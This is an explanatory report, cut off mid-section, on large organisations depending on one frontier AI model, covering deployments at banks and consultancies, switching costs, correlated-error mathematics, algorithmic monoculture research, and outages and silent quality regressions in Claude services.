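# Dependence on a single AI model inside large organisations: correlated failure and leverage

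## What it means for a firm to depend on one model

An organisation has a single-model dependency if its important work would stop or degrade if it lost one AI model, or if that model went wrong. The models concerned are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies, called vendors, train these models and sell access to them, including OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

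Many large organisations now use frontier models for coding, customer support, document review and analysis, and some use a single model for most of this work. Relying on one model creates two risks. Tools that run on the same model can make the same mistakes, so errors that used to occur separately can occur together. Whoever controls access to the model, whether the vendor or a government with authority over the vendor, also gains leverage, because they can extract concessions by threatening to withhold or alter something the organisation cannot quickly replace. In 2026 an outside decision cut customers off from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Ben Lipczynski, a security director at the IT company Origina, argued afterwards in TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* that a policy decision on the other side of the world can do the same operational damage as a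 hack. The Pentagon has also admitted relying on one model.

### How a large firm uses a frontier model

A frontier model usually runs in a data centre that the customer does not own. The customer sends text or files over the network and gets output back. A large firm uses models this way in roughly five places, and the British bank Barclays does so in several of them.

- The firm's own software calls the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. In Barclays' markets business, Claude models classify incoming client emails, add information and route them to operations staff. They handle about 120,000 a day, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Barclays expands Anthropic's Claude across bank operations*.
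- Programmers work with a coding agent. An agent is a model given tools and left to carry out a task over many steps; a coding agent reads the firm's code, edits it and runs the tests. Barclays expects Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to reach half of its developers by the end of 2026 and most of its software engineers in 2027.
- Staff put questions to an internal assistant. The one at Barclays UK went live in 2025 and has more than 16,000 users. Software first looks up relevant passages in a store of documents, then passes them to the model along with the question.
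- A model reviews work that a person or another model has produced. In May 2026 Anthropic launched ten agents for common financial tasks, including the review of audits and valuations, according to Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026).
- The model sits inside something the firm bought from another company. Anthropic has made Claude available across Microsoft 365, the office software suite. The IT services company DXC is bringing Claude into systems that it runs for banks, airlines, insurers and government agencies, Anthropic announced. One of those banks could come to depend on Claude without ever signing a contract with Anthropic.

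How much a withdrawal would hurt a firm depends partly on how far it has rebuilt its work around the model. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic itself is the extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read what their agents write. No vendor can cut Anthropic off from Claude, but a customer organised in this way would not have enough staff to take the work back if it lost access.

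Some recent deployments cover whole firms. KPMG (2026), the accounting and advisory network, announced in May that its global workforce of more than 276,000 would get access to Claude. It also built Claude into Digital Gateway, its platform for tax clients. Its rival PwC had announced a similar programme five days earlier. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026) describes a rollout that begins with US teams and expands toward a workforce of hundreds of thousands. PwC plans to train and certify 30,000 staff. DXC, which has some 115,000 employees, used Claude in its own operations before offering it to clients.

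Most of these numbers count people who have access to a model or have been promised it. They show the scale of a deployment, but not what would happen if the model suddenly became unavailable. A firm can even use a model heavily while planning to move away from it. According to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*, two of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers are trying to cut their employees' use of Claude. Both companies train their own models, which most firms cannot do.

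### Which work stops, and how long replacement takes

A firm can measure its dependence on a model by asking, for each workflow, whether the work would stop or get noticeably worse without the model, and how long it would take to get the work running acceptably on something else. If a translation tool has failover, meaning that its work transfers automatically to a second system when the first stops, losing the first model hardly matters. But if the substitute for a model that processes insurance claims needs two months of testing, the firm depends on that model, even if it spends little on it.

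The broadest figures on outages and on replacing a vendor or model come from the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, a survey of 1,000 senior executives between February and April 2026. Of these executives, 81% said a seven-day outage at their primary AI vendor would have a severe or critical impact, 56% said they would need at least six months to move core AI systems to a different vendor, and 57% said replacing a core model would take significant decoupling or a complete rebuild.

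These numbers may be unreliable. IBM sells products for the problem they describe. They are also estimates, and only 9% of the people who made them claimed an excellent understanding of their own AI dependencies.

Evidence from replacements that firms actually carried out points to shorter times, though still not short ones. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said that their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those:

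- 70% needed a few weeks or more of engineering beyond the change of model, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 13% found that the swap took almost no effort.
- 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the old model.

Switching models takes work because engineers write prompts, connect tools and design tests around the old model's behaviour. A new model may behave differently with the same prompts and tools, even if it is better in general. Some firms also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and that training does not carry over to a successor. PayPal now fine-tunes less, partly for this reason. A gateway, software that passes an organisation's requests to one of several models, can reduce the switch itself to one line of code, but engineers still have to adapt the prompts, tools and tests and redo any fine-tuning.

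Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recommends that firms keep the surrounding software and stored context separate from the model, so that "any one model can go away" without the firm losing control. Sunil (2026), in *Nadella warns companies relying on one AI model may not survive*, notes that Microsoft's cloud business sells the kind of infrastructure he recommends.

The gap between IBM's six months and VentureBeat's weeks is smaller than it looks, because VentureBeat asked about one application and IBM asked about a firm's core systems. Most firms in the VentureBeat survey presumably also chose when to switch and could keep the old model running while they tested the new one. A firm that loses its model without warning can do neither, and has to repair every affected application at once. Weeks per application is probably a fair guess for a planned change and optimistic for a forced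 one.

### Same version, same family, same vendor

Two tools can run on "the same model" in a stricter or looser sense, and the difference determines which events affect both.

In the strictest sense, two tools depend on one model when they run on the same model version, such as Claude Fable 5. A version is a fixed set of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. Both tools therefore share any flaw in those weights, and both need a new version if the vendor retires that one. Retirement is routine and can come while a version is still widely used. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests that Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* examined for March 2026, although OpenAI had already retired it from the ChatGPT interface.

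More loosely, the tools may run on versions from the same family, a line of related models sold under one name. The product menu on Anthropic's *Tribe AI Q and A*, a customer interview on the company's website, lists four families: Mythos (which includes Fable), Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Successive versions in a family have different weights, so a fault in one may be absent from the next, but counting on that would be rash when the same company trained both.

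In the loosest form of dependence, a firm's tools share only a vendor. A firm that writes code with Opus and sorts email with Haiku can lose one Haiku version without affecting its programmers. If Anthropic suspends the firm's account, or a government orders Anthropic to stop serving the firm, both tools stop. Anthropic also offers Claude Code and a separate Code Review product, so a firm can easily end up with one vendor's models writing and checking its code.

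Open-weight models are an exception at the vendor level, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model without the vendor's continuing consent. Many firms do not know whether they have this protection. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

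### Concentration, lock-in and monoculture

Three neighbouring ideas often get mixed up with dependency.

A firm's dependence on one model is different from market concentration, which is the extent to which a few vendors account for an industry's sales. A firm can depend completely on a small vendor in a crowded market, and a firm in a market with two vendors can keep both ready for every task.

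Lock-in comes from switching costs, which are the time, money and lost quality involved in moving work from one model to another. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, gives an older example from databases. SQL, the standard query language, works with any of them, but Oracle also offered its own extension, PL/SQL, and customers wrote decades of business logic in it. Leaving Oracle then meant rewriting all that code. Lock-in of this kind makes a model slower to replace, but it doesn't determine which work stops without the model. A firm can be locked into a tool that it barely needs, and such a firm does not depend on the tool in any meaningful sense.

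A monoculture is a population of systems that share a component and so share its faults. The population can be the tools inside one firm or many separate firms. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 all use Claude. Even if each bank had a tested substitute, and so did not depend on Claude, a flaw in a version they all used could still affect all ten on the same day. If each bank instead relied on a different model and had no substitute, all ten would be dependent, but a flaw specific to one model would affect only the bank using it.

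### A firm with three vendors

A firm that uses several vendors can still depend on one model in each of its functions. Suppose it writes its code with vendor A's model, answers customers with vendor B's and does its financial analysis with vendor C's. If vendor B withdraws its model, customer support stops. The firm still has contracts with A and C, but its support prompts, links to customer records and tests all fit B's model, so support stays down or runs badly until the firm rebuilds them. The same goes for coding if A withdraws its model, and for analysis if C does.

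Using a different vendor for each of the three functions makes it less likely that the firm loses all of them, but more likely that it loses at least one. If each vendor independently has a 1% chance of a long interruption in a given year, a firm that relies on one vendor for everything has a 1% chance of losing all three functions. With three vendors, the chance of losing at least one function is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. The expected number of functions lost is 0.03 either way. This may well be a good trade, and no vendor can now threaten the whole business. But each can still threaten the function it supplies unless the firm has a working substitute for it.

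Real firms resemble this one. Barclays works with Claude and, according to Microsoft, has also arranged to give 100,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The two products serve different purposes. Claude is available inside Microsoft 365, so a firm that adds a second supplier can still end up using the first supplier's model.

### What the multi-model surveys count

The most quoted evidence that firms use several models is a chart in Messer's article of October 2026, which shows the share of enterprises using three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%. Messer is an entrepreneur who wants firms to run thirty or fifty specialised models. The numbers match those in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), published in January for the venture capital firm a16z. The firm discloses there that it invests in OpenAI,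 but the 81% does not obviously flatter OpenAI, so the sample is a bigger concern. An outside contractor questioned 100 executives at very large companies, picked from its own database rather than at random, and a16z warns that the result may over-represent advanced adopters. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about eight points on either side of 81%.

The figure also covers models "in testing or production". In the same survey, 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in production and just over 63% did once testing counted, so about three in ten of the companies in the larger figure had no Anthropic model in production for a withdrawal to disrupt. Wang and colleagues attribute the spread across model families to vendors' different strengths. OpenAI leads in chatbots, knowledge management and customer support, and Anthropic leads in software development and data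 analysis. The firm with three vendors described earlier fits this pattern.

Request records from more than a thousand customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring software, show that over 70% of organisations use three or more models. But this figure counts versions from the same vendor separately, and Datadog also finds that teams are slow to retire old models. A company running Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and one version of Opus would be counted among the 70%, even though it uses a single vendor.

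In a survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value, 18% of executives described a one-vendor strategy, 45% a strategy of two or three vendors, and 28% four or more, while 10% had no deliberate strategy. Among the reasons the institute ranked for having several vendors, fragmentation within the organisation came first and deliberate risk reduction came last. A firm whose departments bought different models may never have checked whether one department's model could do another's work.

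Surveys disagree about how many enterprises use each vendor. The a16z survey found that 78% use OpenAI in production, while VentureBeat put OpenAI at 41% in September and Google at 68%, a figure that includes Google's cloud service. Enterprises that use a vendor's tools also don't always build mainly on them. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, found that 52 of 75 enterprises with OpenAI's agent-building tools treated them as their main platform, against 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. Two firms can therefore report using the same vendors and still be affected very differently when one of those vendors becomes unavailable.

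A firm depends on a model through particular workflows, so counting the model families, models or vendors it uses does not measure its dependence. To measure it, the firm would have to list its important workflows, record the model version each one uses (including versions inside purchased software), then switch that version off in a drill and time the recovery.

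## How a shared model turns separate errors into correlated ones

A model that stays available can still harm a firm by making the same mistake in many places at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because of one shared fault. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the US, also counts components that have only degraded and those with a hidden defect that would have made them fail if they had been needed. It makes sense to count AI flaws the same way. If a firm's coding agent and its invoice agent share a flaw, and only the coding agent has received an input that triggers it, the firm already has a problem in both.

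Error correlation measures how much more often two systems fail on the same inputs than they would by chance. Common-cause failures, in which a shared fault makes both systems fail, raise this correlation. Systems with no common parts can also have correlated errors, because some inputs are hard for all of them. The Eckhardt-Lee model describes this effect for separately written programs.

Suppose two systems each fail on a fraction p of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on p² of inputs. The error correlation r is the excess over p², scaled so that it equals 1 when the two always fail together:

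r = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

At r = 0, the two systems fail together as often as they would by chance. When r is negative, one system tends to be right where the other is wrong, which is ideally what a firm wants from a reviewer.

### Two hundred agents

Suppose a firm runs n agents, each agent has probability p of failing on a given day, and every pair has correlation r. On average np agents fail per day, whatever r is. Correlation changes how far a particular day strays from that average. Each agent adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of failures, and each agent's link to each of the n − 1 others adds another r × p(1 − p). The total is:

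Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The number of pairs of agents grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so in a large group even a small correlation between failures accounts for most of the variance in total failures. The results below are for 200 agents that each fail 1% of the time. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation r | Mean failures per day | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures | Chance of 20 or more |
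|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 13% | under one in a trillion |
| 0.2 | 2 | 9 | 85% | about 3% |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 99% | 1% |

At r = 0.2, most days pass without any failure, and the remaining days have about 13 failures on average.

The last two columns depend on how failures cluster as well as on r, so a firm that has measured r still doesn't know how bad its worst day could be. The figures for r = 0.2 come from a beta-binomial distribution, in which all the agents share a failure probability that varies from day to day. Suppose instead that the agents failed independently on 80% of days and all succeeded or failed together on the other 20%. The correlation would still be 0.2 and the standard deviation still 9, but 20 or more agents would fail on only 0.2% of days, and on those days all 200 would fail.

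Adding agents doesn't solve the problem. If errors are independent, the share of agents that fail on a given day settles near 1% as the group grows. At r = 0.2, the standard deviation of that share never falls below about 4.4 percentage points, and 200 agents average out their errors only as well as five independent ones would. If Claude made independent errors on 1% of the 120,000 emails it sorts for Barclays each day, it would make about 1,200 mistakes a day, with a standard deviation of 35, and a manager could plan staffing around that. At r = 0.2, the standard deviation would be about 5,300.

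### A worker and its reviewer

Correlation does more damage when one system is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose a worker and its reviewer each miss a given fault with probability q. Rearranging the definition of r gives the chance that both miss it:

P(both miss) = q² + rq(1 − q)

If the worker and the reviewer each miss 10% of faults (q = 0.1), both miss the same fault 1% of the time when their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 5.5% at r = 0.5 and 10% at r = 1. Out of 1,000 faults, the worker misses 100. An independent reviewer catches 90 of those, one with r = 0.5 catches 45, and one with r = 1 catches none. Each reviewer would catch 900 if tested alone on all 1,000 faults, so a firm has to test a reviewer on the faults the worker missed to find out whether it is worth having.

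A second run of the same model probably doesn't reach r = 1, because a model's output is partly random and the reviewer gets different instructions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when repetition helps, by studying how often several models learned from one dataset all get the same case wrong. Some errors come from random choices during training, and retraining with fresh randomness gives another chance to get those cases right. Other errors come from the data. If a group makes up one person in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from it, and every model trained on that sample may then fail the group. Retraining doesn't help with this, but a sample of 5,000 people reduces the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

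Outputs vary even less than this when a firm runs the same finished model twice, since the weights stay fixed. A second run should catch the model's occasional mistakes but miss its consistent ones.

Switching to another vendor's model may not bring r close to zero either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three vendors' models. Neither figure can be used as r, because r depends only on whether each system failed.

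### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Sharing a model can also lower the average quality of decisions without any dramatic failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms and which neither can observe. Each firm chooses to rank the candidates with either its own human evaluator, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the combined value of the two hires.

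If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking it would get a fresh opinion about who is best. The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who comes first, the first-placed candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second-placed candidate in that ranking. This is what makes a fresh opinion valuable.
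- A firm that hires second using a human evaluator does better if its rival also used a human, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

Under these conditions, however accurate the humans are, there is an algorithm more accurate than them that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did, even though the two firms would make better hires overall if both used humans.

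The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the humans. The first condition implies that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own human evaluator. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm is indifferent between the two. The firm then gains nothing by using the algorithm itself, but the second condition implies that it loses when its rival uses it, so both firms would be better off if both used humans. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but their combined result is still worse than if both used humans.

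The effect is narrow. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates whose scores contain Gaussian or Laplace noise. But in Plackett-Luce, another standard model of noisy rankings, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In one simulation with 15 candidates and Laplace noise, a firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms should use it.

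The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also small. Welfare is about 4% lower in an example with three candidates. In an example with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans, which is too small a difference for a real firm to notice.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; a different Kleinberg) conclude in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that monoculture "is not that bad". They prove that, for any number of firms and ranking sources, firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible welfare. The proof considers the candidates whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement. If firms that hired earlier have already taken candidates worth at least half of that total, welfare is at least half of the best. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and the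 firms could expect to collect at least that much if each switched to the source it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, they must already be doing at least as well.

The guarantee depends on each source being at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If bias can make the right order only half as likely as the wrong one, the guaranteed share falls from a half to a fifth. If rankings can be arbitrarily wrong, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The proof also assumes that no hire is worse than hiring nobody. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow harmful hires, and in some of their examples sharing turns a positive total into a negative one. Their assumption seems to fit AI agents better, because an agent's mistakes can easily do more harm than leaving the work undone.

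### Failing the same people

Someone who applies for ten jobs may effectively have only one chance if all ten employers screen applications with similar software. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenisation and defines it as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker.

They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A score of 1 means joint failures are as common as chance would produce. The worker and reviewer with q = 0.1 and r = 0.5 score 5.5. At a fixed r, the score rises as systems become more accurate. Two systems that each fail on 1% of cases, with r = 0.2, both fail on only 0.2% of cases, which is about 21 times what chance would produce.

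Bommasani and colleagues first tested whether shared training data makes outcomes more homogeneous. They used US census data to train three models, which predicted a person's employment status, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance coverage. They trained the models either all on the same people or each on different people from the same survey. They ran similar tests on two other datasets and with four kinds of model. Sharing the data generally, though not always, made the models fail the same individuals more often. They found little of this effect when they compared racial groups, so a fairness check on group averages could miss it.

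They then tested shared models, with mixed results. Some of their image classifiers used CLIP, a general-purpose vision model, and others were trained from scratch. Those trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. They guess that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers that used it from picking up the quirks of one small dataset. Among the classifiers that used CLIP, those that left its weights unchanged failed together more than those that fine-tuned it. The language model RoBERTa showed the same pattern.

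A firm that only writes prompts for a frontier model also leaves the weights unchanged, so by analogy its tools' errors would be among the more correlated. But the analogy is loose, and the models in these experiments were far smaller than today's.

### From many firms to many tasks inside one firm

The variance and reviewer formulas apply unchanged inside a single firm, since they don't depend on who owns the agents. Bommasani and colleagues' measure also applies, because it can be used when each system does a different task.

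The hiring result also applies when one firm makes several choices from the same pool. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a committee that wants to hire two people ranks the candidates and hires the first. It can then hire the second person on that ranking, or meet again the next day and make a new ranking of the remaining candidates. If the first condition of the theorem holds, it should meet again. Similarly, a firm that asks a model for its ten best research proposals might do better to combine several independent rankings than to take the top ten from one.

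In the two-firm model, each firm adopts the algorithm because it ignores the harm to its rival. This problem doesn't carry over to a single firm, which bears both effects, so its management can choose whichever arrangement has the better total. Most tasks inside a firm also don't compete with one another. An agent that sorts an email takes nothing away from an agent that reviews code, and for such tasks the theorem gives no reason to expect lower average quality.

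Errors are probably also less correlated between different tasks than between copies of the model doing the same task. An email sorter and a code reviewer rarely see the same input, so they seldom face the same hard case. Their failures can still coincide if the vendor changes the shared model, or if the model misreads something that appears in both kinds of work, such as dates. A firm should expect high correlation between copies on one task and low correlation between departments, except when the model itself breaks and causes trouble in all of them.

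Bommasani and colleagues argue that one rejection need not seriously harm a job applicant, but exclusion from every employer does. Inside one firm, the closest equivalent is a customer whose claim, complaint and appeal all go to the same model. The appeal is worth little if the model repeats the error that led the customer to appeal.

### The case for using one model

The expected number of failures is np at every value of r, so a firm that cares only about the average loses nothing by sharing a model, and gains if the shared model is better than the alternatives. For example, moving half of the 200 agents to a model that fails 3% of the time would raise the expected number of failures from two a day to four.

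Correlation can be an advantage because it concentrates failures on fewer days. At least one of the 200 agents fails on 87% of days if their errors are independent, but on only 1% of days if their errors are perfectly correlated. A firm whose main cost is investigating each incident, whatever its size, would prefer correlated errors. Correlation also helps when a task has several steps that must all succeed. If each of ten steps fails 1% of the time, all ten succeed 90% of the time when their errors are independent and 99% of the time when they are perfectly correlated.

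A single model is easier to test and repair than several. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that sharing spreads the cost of building a good model, and that one improvement benefits everyone who uses it. A firm with one model can reuse its tests, and its staff have only one set of quirks to learn. It can also treat customers more consistently, because similar claims are more likely to get similar answers. Sharing can sometimes also benefit the people being judged. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can help job applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those who receive offers have more choice about where to work.

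The testing argument has a weakness. In the shared-data experiments, the models had nearly the same error rates whether or not they shared data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that some combinations failed the same people more often. A firm can also repair only the faults that someone notices, and a reviewer with the same blind spot is less likely to notice them. Security specialists have had a similar debate about running one operating system everywhere.

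### When the worst case matters more than the average

The average is a good enough guide when failures are reversible and their harms add up, so that ten misrouted emails do about ten times as much harm as one. It becomes a bad guide when the total harm grows faster than the number of failures.

Suppose staff can correct ten failures a day at $1,000 each, and every further failure costs $10,000 because it reaches a customer before staff can correct it. With 200 independent agents that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the expected cost is about $2,000 a day. If the agents are perfectly correlated, none fail on 99 days in 100, and all 200 fail on the other day at a cost of $1.91 million, which averages $19,100 a day. Both cases average two failures a day, so if every failure cost $1,000, the expected cost would be $2,000 a day in both.

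The worst case also matters more when a firm might not survive it. A trading firm that loses its capital in one morning can't keep trading through the many quiet days that would have made up the loss. Recovery is also harder if other firms are in trouble at the same time. If a bank's emergency plan relies on another bank, the same fault could affect both.

Many uses of models within firms, such as sorting email or searching internal documents, probably don't meet these conditions, and a firm can reasonably run them all on one model. Independence is worth paying for where one system is meant to catch another's mistakes, or where many simultaneous errors would overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

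## Outages and unannounced changes in a shared model

A shared model can fail loudly or silently. In a loud failure, it stops answering or returns error messages, and people notice within minutes. The firm can then wait, do the work by hand or switch to a backup system. In a silent failure, the model keeps answering but its answers get worse, and the firm goes on using them because nobody has noticed the problem.

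### How often AI services go down

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. It analysed 471 days of US reports, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). The data contain 3.72 million reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure. Ookla defines a high-signal disruption day as a day when a service received more than ten times its median daily reports for the period.

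The four AI services had six of these days in total in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Each service is counted separately, so two services in trouble on the same date count as two, and the most possible in the first quarter of 2026 was 360. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

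The definition probably inflates Claude's total. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, and those quiet months make up about 40% of the period. If every day before mid-July was quieter than every day after it, Claude's median is at about the 15th percentile of the later days, so ten times the median is a low threshold. ChatGPT had four of the five biggest days for any AI service, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but its threshold is much higher because it also gets many reports on ordinary days.

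User reports also rise with the number of users, and they do not distinguish a server failure from a usage limit that feels the same to the user, as nocode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged* points out. They may also miss API failures, because a firm's software receives the error and no person is there to report it. Ookla's count is good evidence that Claude's users often ran into trouble in early 2026, but not that Claude was many times less reliable than its rivals.

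Vendors' own uptime figures give a better idea of the hours lost. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected them for the 90 days to early September 2026. ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime. OpenAI's API was available 99.94% of the time and Anthropic's 99.5%, or a little over one hour and about 11 hours of downtime. These are averages across models and types of customer. The seven-day outage that IBM asked executives about would be far longer than any of these totals.

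### When several services fail together

A single fault can disrupt several of a vendor's products. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT, the API and the coding agent Codex all had errors over nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to an infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system had extended routine work to network devices outside its intended scope. The provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks then dropped more traffic. In another incident, OpenAI's own configuration update disrupted the same three products by breaking an internal service they all used. A firm that kept one OpenAI product as a backup for another would have gained little in either case.

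Different vendors can also depend on the same cloud provider or data centre. Ookla cites an AWS failure on 20 October 2025 and an Azure failure nine days later as cloud problems that affected users of AI services.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (SpaceXAI's model) all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages are common, but Walker called it unusual for all three to go down at once in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). The times and causes below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

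| Service | Pacific time | Cause, according to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 6:30 to 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | about 6:30 to 10:00 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 to 8:17, then a second period of errors until 9:55 at the latest | A routing error, for the first period |

The Claude and Grok outages are the two most likely to have shared a cause. The services failed at almost the same time. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them, and Anthropic did not say whether its infrastructure issue was in Memphis.

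ChatGPT's part is harder to explain. Some press coverage blamed an Azure region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports speculation that people locked out of Grok and Claude overloaded ChatGPT. Failures can spread this way between services that share no components, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. Downdetector data also makes the overload theory less likely. Reports peaked at about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok, against more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, so the displaced users were probably few compared with ChatGPT's own.

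It may also have been a coincidence. Given the uptime figures above, independent outages would take ChatGPT and Claude down together for about three minutes a quarter (0.0036 × 0.006 × 90 days), equivalent to one half-hour overlap roughly every three years. Such an overlap would be rare, but not rare enough to prove a shared cause.

Google reported no Gemini outage that day, so a firm with Gemini as its backup could have kept working, but one that had paired Claude with ChatGPT or Grok might not have. Notebookcheck notes that outsiders can rarely tell which vendors share infrastructure.

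### How a model can change under the same name

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and said, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (Willison, 2024).

The weights are only one part of what produces an answer, though. A request to a coding agent goes through several steps:

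1. The product adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the vendor. It also sets how long the model should reason and decides how much of the earlier conversation to include.
2. A router picks a server.
3. The server's chips use the weights to give every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Each type of chip needs its own version of the software.
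4. Another piece of software picks one of the likelier tokens, and the server repeats the calculation for the next one.

An engineer can change any of these steps while leaving the weights and the version name the same. Between August 2025 and April 2026, faults or bad decisions at Anthropic affected all four.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic found three separate faults, described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

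- **Routing.** From 5 August a router sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, began to cause errors in choosing tokens. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.
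- **A compiler bug.** A compiler translates software into instructions for a particular chip. A hidden bug in the one for TPUs disrupted the search for the most probable tokens, and Haiku 3.5 gave worse answers for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened a public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing fault began. Anthropic says the delay arose because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user sent to a wrong server tended to go back to it. One employee could therefore get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same version got none.

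Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. This variety limited the damage, because a fault on Google's TPUs could not affect requests that ran on other chips, but it also made the faults harder to recognise. The company promised to run more sensitive quality tests in more places. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

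### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users of Claude Code complained of declining quality for about six weeks in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three separate changes. All three were to the software around the model, so firms that called Claude through the API were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent and much faster. A message in the program explained the change, but most users kept the new default, and many found Claude Code less capable. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

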